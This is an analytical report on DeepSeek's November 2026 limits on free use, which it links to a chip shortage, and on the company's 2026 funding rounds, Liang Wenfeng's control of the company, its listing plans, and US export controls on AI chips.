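中国新闻周刊 compares token use with computing power across China. Official figures put the country's token use at 100 billion a day in early 2024 and 500 trillion a day in June 2026, a 5,000-fold increase, while its computing power for AI only tripled. The magazine concludes that demand has grown over 1,600 times as much as supply, but if the gap were anywhere near that large, almost every request would fail. Each token takes much less computation than it did in 2024, especially when an agent sends text that is already cached, and much of the computing power in 2024 was probably used for other work. The figures show that demand has grown very fast, but they don't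 measure how many chips are missing.

### Competition between training and inference

冀 cites the view in the industry that DeepSeek had to choose between training, its paying API customers and its free users. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in July that his team knew how to train its next models but was short of computing power. If so, moving chips from training to the free app would have delayed the work he considers most important.

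Training and inference are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to improve the October version of V4.1 Flash, a model attempts many practice tasks and learns from the results. Most of the computation goes into generating these attempts, which is the same work the servers do for users, so the same chips often suit both.

The daily quota offers some indirect evidence that DeepSeek is short of chips outside office hours too. Users who reach the quota have to wait until the next day, though DeepSeek could lift it at night if the shortage were limited to office hours. One explanation is that DeepSeek uses the quieter hours for training. But a daily quota is also simpler to run and explain, and people may well chat most in the evening.

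Tian also suggests that DeepSeek may test new models on the same chips that serve its users. A release would then mean fitting a model with hundreds of billions of parameters into a data centre that is already nearly full. DeepSeek released the new V4.1 Flash on 17 October, two days after the long outage and one day after 澎湃新闻 published Tian's comments. Tian had warned against reading too much into matches like this, because DeepSeek releases something every month or two. Incidents occurred every four or five days in October, so one could easily have come just before a release by chance.

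Training and free use don't necessarily compete for every chip. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, a compact number format that Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support directly. DeepSeek has run finished models on the 910C by converting them to another format. Using such chips for free users would therefore take little computing power away from training. The newer Ascend 950 series does support FP8, so DeepSeek has to decide whether to use those chips for training or for serving users.

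### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

No reliable public figure exists for how much computing power DeepSeek has. The 10,000 Nvidia A100s that Liang reportedly bought before the export controls are only a starting point for an estimate, since they are now old and DeepSeek has added other chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the computing power that AI developers use, but it covers only five American companies.

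Tech Buzz China, discussing a leaked question-and-answer session between Liang and investors, puts 16,000 Ascend 910Cs on a par with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It equates one Blackwell with 4.5 to 5.1 of Huawei's 950-series chips, close to Liang's own estimate of four. These ratios are useful for judging an order of Huawei chips, but they can't be used to work out DeepSeek's total stock. They also compare calculating speed, whereas decode depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory.

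According to Epoch AI, Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for prefill and planned the 950DT, which reads its memory 2.5 times as fast, only for the fourth quarter of 2026. If decode was DeepSeek's bottleneck, the Huawei chip better suited to it was at best just becoming available when the limits began.

### Why didn't the new money help?

DeepSeek could raise 105.5 billion yuan in October and still run short of computing power in November because chips take a long time to arrive. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst, as saying that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. If the wait was already that long in the summer, even chips ordered with money from the June funding round would not arrive before mid-2027.

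While it waited, DeepSeek could also rent chips or buy older ones, so its capacity may have grown considerably and still fallen behind demand. 冀 writes that capacity clearly failed to keep up with demand, but gives figures only for demand.

### Did the new US rule cause the limits?

DeepSeek's limits appeared before the US Commerce Department announced its rule on computing power in data centres abroad on 16 November. The rule took effect on the 19th. Developers had found the quota system in the website's code on the 14th, and users had been reporting the limits since the 15th. IT之家 published its list of all three limits before noon on 16 November in Beijing, when it was still the evening of the 15th in Washington.

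DeepSeek could have expected the rule and acted early. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese companies were rushing to secure computing power abroad. This would have affected DeepSeek if it was renting chips abroad, or if it expected other companies to lose access and compete for the chips in China. But the rush may only reflect the shortage at home, and no DeepSeek notice or statement mentions the rule. The company was also already trying to spread its load by August.

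Older US policy is a more plausible cause. The United States has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022, so Chinese companies have fewer chips to choose from and wait longer for them. The November rule didn't start the shortage but could prolong it.

### Which explanation fits best?

Growing demand best explains the timing, since API use rose sharply in the autumn while the number of app users stayed about the same. Slow chip delivery is also an essential part of the explanation, because demand would not have been a problem for long if DeepSeek could have turned its new money into chips within weeks. This would still be true if the story about WorkBuddy's overflow turned out to be wrong. Competition from training is plausible and fits what Liang told investors, but there are no figures for how many chips training uses.

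The shortage also seems to have been specific to DeepSeek, or at least to China. Several other companies were offering V4.1 Flash at discounts of 20% to 50% in November, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had no room for more customers. There were enough chips to run the model, but DeepSeek either couldn't get them or chose not to pay for them to serve its free users.

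## Why limit free users instead of charging them?

DeepSeek probably limited free use in November instead of charging for it mainly because it was short of chips more than money. A subscription would have brought in money at once, but DeepSeek would have had to wait a long time to turn that money into chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also had little interest in the consumer business. By the end of November there were several signs of a paid plan, but DeepSeek had not announced a price or date.

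### Five ways to deal with a shortage

A company without enough computing power can slow the service for everyone, raise its API prices, sell subscriptions, give free users a smaller model, or ration free use.

If the company does nothing, service slows down. Suppose 120 requests arrive every second and the servers can handle 100. After a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 12 seconds. The queue keeps growing until enough people give up. Agents are delayed most because they send one request after another, so 12 extra seconds on each of 50 requests add 10 minutes to a task. Much of the harm would therefore fall on paying customers, who can switch to another company that hosts the same open weights. According to 21世纪经济报道, most problems on DeepSeek's status page in the first half of 2026 were of this kind, such as slow responses and stalled answers.

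DeepSeek raised its API prices in August. Rao (2026), in *DeepSeek is preparing users for a big price hike*, reported that customers had received notice of a "significant" increase, and PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026) reported that the new peak prices were four times the old ones. But a higher price frees chips only if customers buy less. According to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, Liang had told investors in May that DeepSeek was already so cheap that doubling the price would hardly change the number of tokens people used.

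He also argued that other hosts couldn't make a profit at DeepSeek's prices, but in November those hosts processed about four-fifths of the October version's tokens on OpenRouter. Higher prices may therefore have sent customers elsewhere and reduced DeepSeek's load more than he expected.

A subscription looks easy to justify financially. *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (财能圈, 2026) puts DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan. It gives a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) of 82.9% for the API and 44.6% overall. If nearly all the revenue came from the API and the free app explains the difference between the margins, free use cost about 180 million yuan over the seven months. That is 26 million yuan a month, or 0.20 yuan per monthly user. A subscription at 20 yuan a month would cover this cost if one user in a hundred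 signed up.

These figures should be treated with caution because 财能圈 is a self-published commentary, and it also puts annualised revenue at over $1 billion, more than eight times the average rate for those seven months. But even if the estimate of 26 million yuan is several times too low, the free app costs little for a company that had just raised 105.5 billion.

The harder problem is that subscribers would mostly be the heaviest users, and they would expect to use the app more than before. DeepSeek would be selling capacity it didn't have, and it would still need to limit everyone who didn't pay.

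Moving free users to a smaller model would not have helped much, because DeepSeek had none that obviously needed less computing power. The older V4 Flash takes more computation to read text and needs a much larger cache. Shortening the model's reasoning would have saved more, since a low effort setting can cut output by about 60%. But every free user would then get somewhat worse answers to hard questions, and few would know why.

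DeepSeek limited free use instead of charging for it. The limits mainly hurt people with long conversations. They work immediately and require no payment system, and DeepSeek can tighten or relax them from one day to the next.

DeepSeek risks losing users by limiting free use, and it was already losing them. 财能圈 cites QuestMobile figures showing that DeepSeek had 20.3% fewer monthly users in June 2026 than a year earlier, while the two larger Chinese AI apps grew. But DeepSeek earns nothing from its app and has too few chips, so it saves money and computing power, at least in the short run, when a user leaves for a rival's free chatbot.

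### What did Liang tell investors?

Liang's talk to investors lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes, including about an hour of questions. It took place in May, probably on the 20th, though 冀 dates it to July. The file that 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) published is dated 20 May. Investors in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 that the meeting was in May and that the record was genuine. On 18 June, Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) also mentioned an online meeting "last month".

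The July date probably comes from the leak. On 23 July, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reported that the transcript had begun to circulate the night before.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. Someone made it with speech recognition and had an AI tidy it up, without separating the speakers, so the general argument is more reliable than the numbers. For example, one summary on 虎嗅's page attributes computing power equal to 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips to DeepSeek, while another attributes it to China as a whole.

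Computing power was Liang's main concern. He told investors that DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what its chips could train, and that it had never reached a size beyond which larger models stopped being better. By his estimate, the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions in China. Training one of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting research, and even 50 billion yuan wouldn't be enough for DeepSeek to do it.

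His goal was AGI, and he laid out the steps towards it: reasoning models in 2025, agents in 2026, then models that keep learning after their release, models that can develop their own successors, and finally robots. He saw consumer and business products as by-products of this work. He compared the commercial opportunities so far to sesame seeds and the later ones to a watermelon, and expected it to be a long time before DeepSeek turned fully to commercial business.

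According to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), Liang didn't find selling API access all that attractive, even though it is the part of the company that makes money. A few people could maintain it without sales staff or customer service, and customers would come by themselves.

He was blunter about the app, saying that DeepSeek had put little effort into it in 2025 and at one point didn't want to keep serving its users, but they wouldn't leave. In *梁文锋“量化”聊天*, 袁心玥 (2026) quotes him as calling them a pure cost for now, though he thought they might be useful later. But he also recalls in the transcript that when users flooded in during early 2025, the company worked hard to serve them well and didn't try to profit from them.

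### Did DeepSeek protect its paying customers?

Many people concluded that DeepSeek was limiting free users to keep capacity for the API. The economics support this. Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. A 600,000-yuan server running the API should therefore bring in 60,000 yuan a month, while the same server running the free app brings in nothing. Over five years, the API server would earn six times its price, before electricity and other running costs.

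DeepSeek did not change the API's rules when it limited the app. If the estimate from 财能圈's figures is roughly right, free use made up about 70% of the direct cost of running DeepSeek's services, so restricting it could make a lot of computing capacity available.

But DeepSeek hasn't said where the freed capacity went, and there are no data on it. Some may have gone to training. Liang's talk supports that explanation at least as well, since he cared more about the next model than about API sales. Some may have stayed in the app, where limits on the heaviest users leave more capacity for the rest. An app that is overloaded in the evening would need a quota even if DeepSeek had no API.

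Free users clearly came last when DeepSeek divided its chips. Whether paying customers or training came first is still unknown.

### Is a paid plan coming?

In October DeepSeek merged the teams behind its website, app, developer platform and Harness agent software into one product department under Cui Tianyi, who had led the Harness team. In November some people saw quota code on DeepSeek's website that mentioned a "Coding Plan" and predicted that the company would launch its first consumer subscription together with a V4.1 Pro model, IT之家 reported.

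The quota appeared within a day or so of that report, which shows that the code was a good guide to DeepSeek's intentions. However, companies often prepare features that they release much later or never. The name "Coding Plan" also suggests a package for programmers, which would do little for the people who had asked to pay for longer conversations.

A stronger sign came on 26 November, when, according to 袁心玥, DeepSeek added a button below each answer that shows how many tokens the exchange used and what they would cost at API prices. At those prices, a greeting cost 0.000156 yuan off-peak, for 60 tokens of input and 24 of output. Most of the input was presumably instructions that DeepSeek's software adds, since a greeting is only a token or two. A similar greeting at peak time, with a longer answer, cost 0.000528 yuan, according to 高恒说's *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表* (2026).

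Some in the industry think the button is meant to get users accustomed to paying, according to 周夏林's *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？* (2026). DeepSeek had not said whether this was true. The card the button opens still labels the chat as free, as 凤凰网科技's *一轮对话消耗2分钱，DeepSeek开始“打表计费”了* (2026) notes.

The button could also make a subscription harder to sell, because it shows how little an ordinary chat costs. It showed 凤凰网科技 a cost of 0.02 yuan for one short exchange. Ten such exchanges a day would cost 6 yuan a month, so a 20-yuan subscription would be a bad deal for most people.

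The numbers are more useful to heavy users. If a novelist sends a message in a conversation of 300,000 tokens, the earlier text costs 0.006 yuan off-peak while it is in the cache and 0.30 yuan once it is no longer cached. Someone who sees the cost rise fifty-fold after a break may decide to start a new conversation with a summary of the old one, which would save DeepSeek computing power without charging the user.

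If DeepSeek starts charging, it will probably charge for heavy use and leave basic chat free. 财能圈 expects this too, and suggests long agent tasks as the obvious thing to sell. On 29 November, *DeepSeek要收费了？你会买单吗？* (林司楠, 2026) still said only that DeepSeek might be preparing to charge.

### What do other companies offer free users?

Charging for basic chat is risky for DeepSeek because its Chinese rivals offer it free. Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao were still free at the end of November, according to 林司楠. ByteDance's Doubao, the largest Chinese AI app with 382 million monthly users in June, sells premium services alongside its free version. All three owners are large internet companies that can pay for a free chatbot out of other income.

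OpenAI offers ChatGPT free with limits and sells two plans, Go for $8 a month and Plus for $20. 财能圈 cites an April report in *The Information* that OpenAI expected Plus to shrink from 44 million subscribers in 2025 to 9 million in 2026, and Go to grow from 3 million to 112 million. At these prices, the two plans' combined subscribers would grow about 2.6-fold, but their monthly income would rise only 19%, from $904 million to $1.08 billion. A cheap plan can make sense for a company that wants more users and can get the chips to serve them, but DeepSeek was short of computing power.

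Some free limits depend on how busy the servers are. 21世纪经济报道 writes that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, switched to such limits in 2026. At busy times, they may cut off a free user's conversation or quietly reduce how much of it the model takes into account. The newspaper doesn't name a source for this.

A limit of this kind wastes less capacity than DeepSeek's daily quota, because free users can do more when the servers are quiet. But users would find it even harder to predict. Reducing context invisibly is arguably worse than showing a notice, since users may blame the model for forgetting things or not realise that an answer ignores half their document.

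### Did DeepSeek treat its users unfairly?

冀 argues that a company can choose not to make money from consumers but shouldn't neglect them, and that a product with so many users needs clearer rules. The lack of warning did the most damage, because people learned of the seven-day rule only after a conversation was closed.

The best defence of not announcing the limits is that an announcement could have made the shortage worse. If DeepSeek had given a week's notice, many users would have reopened all their old conversations to keep them active, and the model would have had to process the full text of each one again. If a company publishes a quota, it may also have to break that promise when demand rises, and people with automated programs know exactly how much they can take. Users had paid nothing, and they could still export their conversations.

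This defence justifies giving no advance notice, but not staying silent afterwards. DeepSeek could have published the seven-day rule on the day it took effect and explained why some people lost access after 72 hours. The website already tracked each user's remaining quota, so DeepSeek could probably have displayed it with little extra work. Google's Gemini shows users how much of their quota they have used, according to 袁心玥. If DeepSeek had shown the remaining quota, a student could have saved the last few questions for the most important part of a thesis, even if the quota had to change every day.

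## Who invested in DeepSeek in 2026, and on what terms?

DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan in two funding rounds in 2026. Liang Wenfeng put in 20 billion himself, Tencent another 20 billion and the battery maker CATL 15 billion. Nearly all the outside investors agreed to have no vote. DeepSeek hasn't published the amounts, which come from unnamed people who know about the deals, but China's company register lists the investors and their relative shares.

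### Why did DeepSeek turn to outside investors?

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, was DeepSeek's only source of capital before 2026, but DeepSeek's spending had grown far beyond its income. It spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of the year, 23 times its reported revenue, according to TechHorizon's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026). The net loss was only a little over 700 million yuan, presumably because accounting spreads the cost of equipment over several years, but DeepSeek still needs the cash when it pays for the servers.

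DeepSeek was also losing researchers to competitors, including ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). It had about 300 employees in September and wanted to hire 150 more. A funding round can help a company keep and hire researchers because it puts a price on the company's shares, so researchers who are offered shares have some idea what they are worth.

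### The June round

DeepSeek began looking for outside money in April and reportedly closed the round in mid-June. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) gives these sums:

- Liang: 20 billion yuan
- Tencent: 10 billion
- CATL and a related fund: 5 billion
- NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital: 3 billion each
- Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang: 1.5 billion each
- The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund: 0.98 billion

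NetEase and JD.com are internet companies, and Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang are investment firms. The sums add up to 51 billion yuan, in line with reports of slightly more than 50 billion.

Reports disagree about what DeepSeek was worth after the round. Dina puts the valuation at $52 billion to $59 billion. A source told Jiang it was about 400 billion yuan, the top of that range, while 智通财经 puts it at just over 350 billion yuan.

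The company register supports the lower figure. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (敖瑾, 2026) reports that the national AI fund owned about 0.28% of DeepSeek in July. If the fund paid 0.98 billion yuan for that stake, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan (0.98 ÷ 0.0028). In that case, the investors bought about 15% of the company, including almost 6% that went to Liang.

### How did Liang keep control?

The outside investors, apart from the national AI fund, invested in DeepSeek indirectly, through a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengli that owns the shares. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, and the limited partners supply money and share the profits. Chengli's general partner is a company called Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of it.

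Liang therefore decides how Chengli votes in DeepSeek shareholder votes. Tencent benefits if DeepSeek becomes more valuable, but it can't vote against a plan it dislikes. TechHorizon reports that the investors also had to agree not to sell for five years, so they can't leave before the middle of 2031.

The national AI fund is a direct shareholder with a vote, but its 0.28% stake is too small to block anything. Chinese company law also lets direct shareholders inspect a company's minutes and financial reports, and that right may matter more to the fund than its vote.

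Liang controlled DeepSeek mainly because he already owned most of it. Before the round, he raised the stake he holds in his own name from 1% to 34%. Some reports give too much weight to the 20 billion yuan he invested when explaining his control. It was about two fifths of the money raised, but Dina calls it a controlling share of the round and Jiang calls it nearly half.

After both rounds, Liang's direct and indirect holdings came to about 67.42%, according to an estimate cited by IT之家. This is just over the two-thirds majority that a Chinese company of this type needs for its most important decisions, such as a merger or a change to its articles of association. Liang could therefore make these decisions alone even if every investor had votes in proportion to its shares. Another large round would probably take him below two thirds, which would make the partnerships much more important to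 his control.

### The October round

DeepSeek was already discussing a new funding round by mid-July, a month after the last one closed. One reason was that it had let only a few investors into the June round and others still wanted to take part, according to *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026).

DeepSeek originally aimed to raise 50 billion yuan. It increased the target to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*. On 30 October the technology news site *The Information* reported a final amount of 105.5 billion from nearly 30 investors. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) summarises that report, which gave DeepSeek's valuation as 615.5 billion yuan including the new money. These figures imply that the company was worth 510 billion before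 the investment (615.5 − 105.5) and that the new investors bought 17.1% of it (105.5 ÷ 615.5).

The register implies a slightly lower value. DeepSeek's registered capital, a nominal sum that shows how the shares are divided but not their price, rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, so the new investors received 17.4% of the company. If they paid 105.5 billion for that, DeepSeek was worth about 500 billion before the round and 605 billion after it. Reports in July and September also valued it at 500 billion before the round. The difference between 605 billion and 615.5 billion is less than 2%, so it hardly matters, but the higher figure is less certain than its precision suggests.

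The structure was the same as in June. The money went into a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, with Chengce as general partner again. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, confirms that the partnership's investors have no votes. It isn't clear whether they also agreed to a five-year lock-up.

The table compares the two rounds, with amounts in billions of yuan. Several October amounts are calculated from the investors' percentages in the register, as explained below.

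| | June round | October round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | 51 | 105.5 |
| Value of DeepSeek before the new money | about 300 | 500–510 |
| Value including the new money | about 350 (400 in some reports) | 605–615.5 |
| Share of the company sold | about 15% | about 17% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
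| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek in June and the same amount again in October. It received about 2.9% of the company for the first investment and 1.7% for the second. Its stake is now about 4%, because the new shares issued in October diluted its older ones.

### How much of this do official records confirm?

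DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount or other details of the October round by 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The evidence is of two kinds:

- **Company register:** the 31 new partners in Chengyan and their percentages, Chengyan's 17.265% stake in DeepSeek, Chengce's role as general partner, Liang's 99% of Chengce, and the national AI fund's direct stake.
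- **Unnamed sources:** the amounts in yuan, both valuations, the five-year lock-up, and the reasons for doubling the target.

Journalists learned from people who knew about the deals that the investors have no votes, which is also what you would expect from a limited partnership with Liang's company in charge.

The register doesn't contain the sum of 105.5 billion yuan. It lists contributions to Chengyan of only 3.44 billion, another nominal figure, but the partners' percentage shares can be used to check the reported amounts. Tencent has 9.5653% of Chengyan, so if it paid 10 billion yuan, as reported, all the partners together paid 104.5 billion. Based on that total, Monolith paid 7.5 billion and the investment firm Boyu Capital paid 3.5 billion, and both amounts match press reports. The unnamed sources therefore seem to have been well informed.

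This leaves about 1 billion yuan that didn't go through Chengyan. The new shares were 17.43% of DeepSeek and Chengyan holds 17.265%, so someone else received about 0.16%. At the pre-round valuation of 500 billion yuan, those shares cost 0.98 billion yuan, exactly what the national AI fund reportedly paid in June. The fund probably invested that amount directly a second time, but this is only a guess based on the arithmetic.

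### Terms without negotiation

Demand for shares was so high that DeepSeek could choose its investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), a report in 科创板日报, a newspaper that covers Shanghai's technology stock market, describes the selection. Investors from the June round got priority. DeepSeek checked the names of the others and turned down at least one investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Some investors asked for better terms but learned that the terms were not negotiable. Investors also received little information about the company.

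Some industrial companies could take part only by putting money into an investment firm's fund, which then joined Chengyan. Many more companies therefore have money in DeepSeek than the list of 31 partners shows. Thirteen listed companies have money in Monolith's fund alone, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and the AI chip designer MetaX.

One state investor stayed out because its rules don't allow it to invest through such a structure. Others decided to wait after working out how much taxes and fees would reduce their returns. Investors who buy in at a valuation of 500 billion yuan need the company to grow much more to make a good profit. They also have to trust Liang to achieve that growth, though he has little interest in selling products.

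### State investors and chipmakers

State investors supplied about 1 billion yuan in June and about 28 billion in October. Most of the increase came from the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, and from CITIC Securities, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life. Based on the percentages in the register, these five and their related funds paid about 26 billion.

*The Information* also named the chipmakers SMIC, which manufactures processors that other companies design, and CXMT, which makes memory chips. The register lists a fund linked to SMIC with 1.6% of Chengyan, or about 1.7 billion yuan. It doesn't list CXMT by name, but GigaDevice, a chip company with the same chairman as CXMT, Zhu Yiming, paid about 1.5 billion yuan, and a fund connected with GigaDevice paid about 3.5 billion. CXMT's money may have come through a fund of this kind.

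The other new investors include the delivery company Meituan, the social network Xiaohongshu, the travel company Ctrip, the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea and the carmaker Geely. Most of them have an obvious use for language models. Vivo could build one into its phones, for instance, and Ctrip could use one to plan trips.

### Why did DeepSeek double the target?

*The Information* gave two reasons for doubling the target, the first being the price of Nvidia chips. According to TechHorizon, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen in China from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries.

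The higher server price explains only a small part of the 55 billion yuan increase. At 15 million yuan each, 50 billion would have bought about 3,300 servers. At 19 million each, the same servers cost 63 billion. Even if DeepSeek had planned to spend all the money on servers, the higher price would have added only 13 billion.

At that price in China, even the whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy only about 5,550 servers, with 44,000 chips in total. Liang had told investors that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 comparable chips.

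The other reason was to protect DeepSeek in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. Shares of MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese AI companies that had gone public earlier, fell sharply in the summer when a ban on sales by their early investors ended. If prices keep falling, DeepSeek may find it much harder to raise money in 2027, so it made sense to take more while investors were eager. This precaution and the number of investors who wanted to join probably explain more of the increase than the price of chips does.

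### What will DeepSeek do with the money?

DeepSeek wanted the money for computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff, according to 智通财经. The largest known project is a planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, which TechNode reported on in September.

On 24 November, DeepSeek also added new activities to its entry in the company register, including two classes of telecom services and the import and export of goods and technology. IT之家 explains that one class covers data centres, network nodes and bandwidth, and the other covers information services and data processing. This would fit a company that plans to run more of its own data centres. But DeepSeek still needs a licence for telecom services, and companies often register activities they never take up.

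This funding came too late to prevent the limits on free users in November. *The Information* first reported on 22 October that the round was complete, less than four weeks before the limits began. The register recorded the new shareholder only on 17 November, two days after the limits began. It lists the amounts investors have promised rather than paid, so DeepSeek may not have had all the money by then.

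DeepSeek faces other delays besides the long wait for chips. It needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and its engineers have to connect and test thousands of servers. If the chips come from Huawei, the engineers may also have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's chips.

Some of the money from the October round may also stay in the bank for years as a reserve against a bubble. The more DeepSeek keeps in reserve, the less it can spend on servers to relieve the shortage, even once chips are available.

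### Plans for a stock market listing

DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public on the STAR Market, the part of the Shanghai Stock Exchange for technology companies. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported in July that DeepSeek wanted to finish its financial accounts by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027, and list in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that DeepSeek would reorganise after the funding round to prepare for a possible listing in early 2027.

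These dates all come from unnamed sources, and the early ones look optimistic. Before a Chinese company can apply to list, it must complete preparation with a securities firm, known as tutoring, which usually takes several months. On 9 September, CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's business but had not yet signed a tutoring agreement, according to 金融界. An application before the end of the year would therefore be quick.

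DeepSeek took one visible step towards a listing in late September, when it hired Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse, as its first chief financial officer. Liang had previously said that he was in no hurry to list the company and that a listing was not his goal (刘晓洁, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面*).

CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing, and a company it owns has invested 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek. CITIC Securities therefore has its own reasons to want a high share price, which matters to public investors reading its assessment of what DeepSeek is worth.

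To list its shares, DeepSeek would have to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks and suppliers. Outsiders might then learn how much it spends on chips and how much the free app costs to run, which they can now only estimate.

### Secure supply or outside influence?

Supporters of the new investors think they can help DeepSeek secure the computing power it lacks. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres and networks, and CATL makes batteries that can store electricity for data centres. SMIC makes processors and CXMT makes memory, both of which AI chips need. 刘晓洁 notes that investors from the semiconductor industry have close links to the supply of computing power. When chips are scarce, a supplier that owns part of a customer has a reason to serve it before others offering the same price.

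However, the suppliers' shares are small. The SMIC-linked fund owns 1.6% of Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so the fund indirectly owns less than 0.3% of DeepSeek. If SMIC helped DeepSeek at the expense of a large customer, it would lose far more from that customer than it could gain from its shares. SMIC also can't deliver chips it doesn't have the capacity to make. The investment may make cooperation easier, but it isn't a supply contract.

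TechHorizon also mentions a worry that AI investment is becoming circular. For example, a chipmaker might invest 1 billion yuan in an AI company, which then spends it on that chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker would report higher sales and the AI company a higher valuation, although no money had come from anyone who uses AI. DeepSeek and CXMT have similar ties on a small scale. A DeepSeek fund bought about 175 million yuan of CXMT's shares when CXMT went public, and CXMT then reportedly invested in DeepSeek. The amount is far too small to have inflated either company's value, but the worry would be more serious if DeepSeek bought large numbers of chips from its own investors.

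The main concern about the state investors is that they could influence what DeepSeek does, though they have almost no formal power to do so. Those in the partnership have no votes, Liang owns about two thirds of the company, and he refused to negotiate the terms. But a telecom company that houses DeepSeek's servers could still put pressure on it, because moving thousands of servers is slow and expensive.

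The Chinese government also doesn't need shares to influence DeepSeek. It decides who gets telecom licences, approves stock market listings and sets the rules for chatbots, and it already had these powers when High-Flyer was still funding DeepSeek. The rise in state money from 2% to 27% is therefore better evidence that the state wants DeepSeek to succeed than that it has taken control. 科创板日报 reports that many investors joined partly to support Chinese AI models.

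Liang may have more reason to limit Tencent's influence than any other investor's. Tencent is a DeepSeek customer through WorkBuddy and now owns about 4% of the company, but it also develops its own models and runs a rival chatbot, Yuanbao. If Tencent had a say in DeepSeek's decisions or detailed knowledge of its plans, it could use either to help its own products.

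## How far has the United States cut off Chinese access to its chips?

By early December 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, and the United States had begun to restrict the main alternative, renting them in data centres abroad. The US government still allowed some sales of an older chip, the H200, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China and the Chinese government was holding back a large consignment. Data centres that already served Chinese customers had until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so much of the effect was still to come.

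### Export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions a year later. Since November 2023, companies with a Chinese parent have also needed a licence to receive such chips in other countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce it. BIS relaxed its policy on H200 chips in January 2026, then restricted rented chips in November. The controls have not tightened steadily, but there is a clear long-term trend towards restriction, according to the law firm Morrison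 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Why are H200s not reaching China?

The H200 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 but reads its memory about 40% faster, which makes it well suited to decode. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to refuse nearly all applications to sell chips of this class to China. It has judged each application individually since 15 January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect.

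According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters seeking a licence must certify that customers in the United States have enough supply, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also asks for a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, to prevent buyers from quietly renting the chips to companies that would not get a licence themselves.

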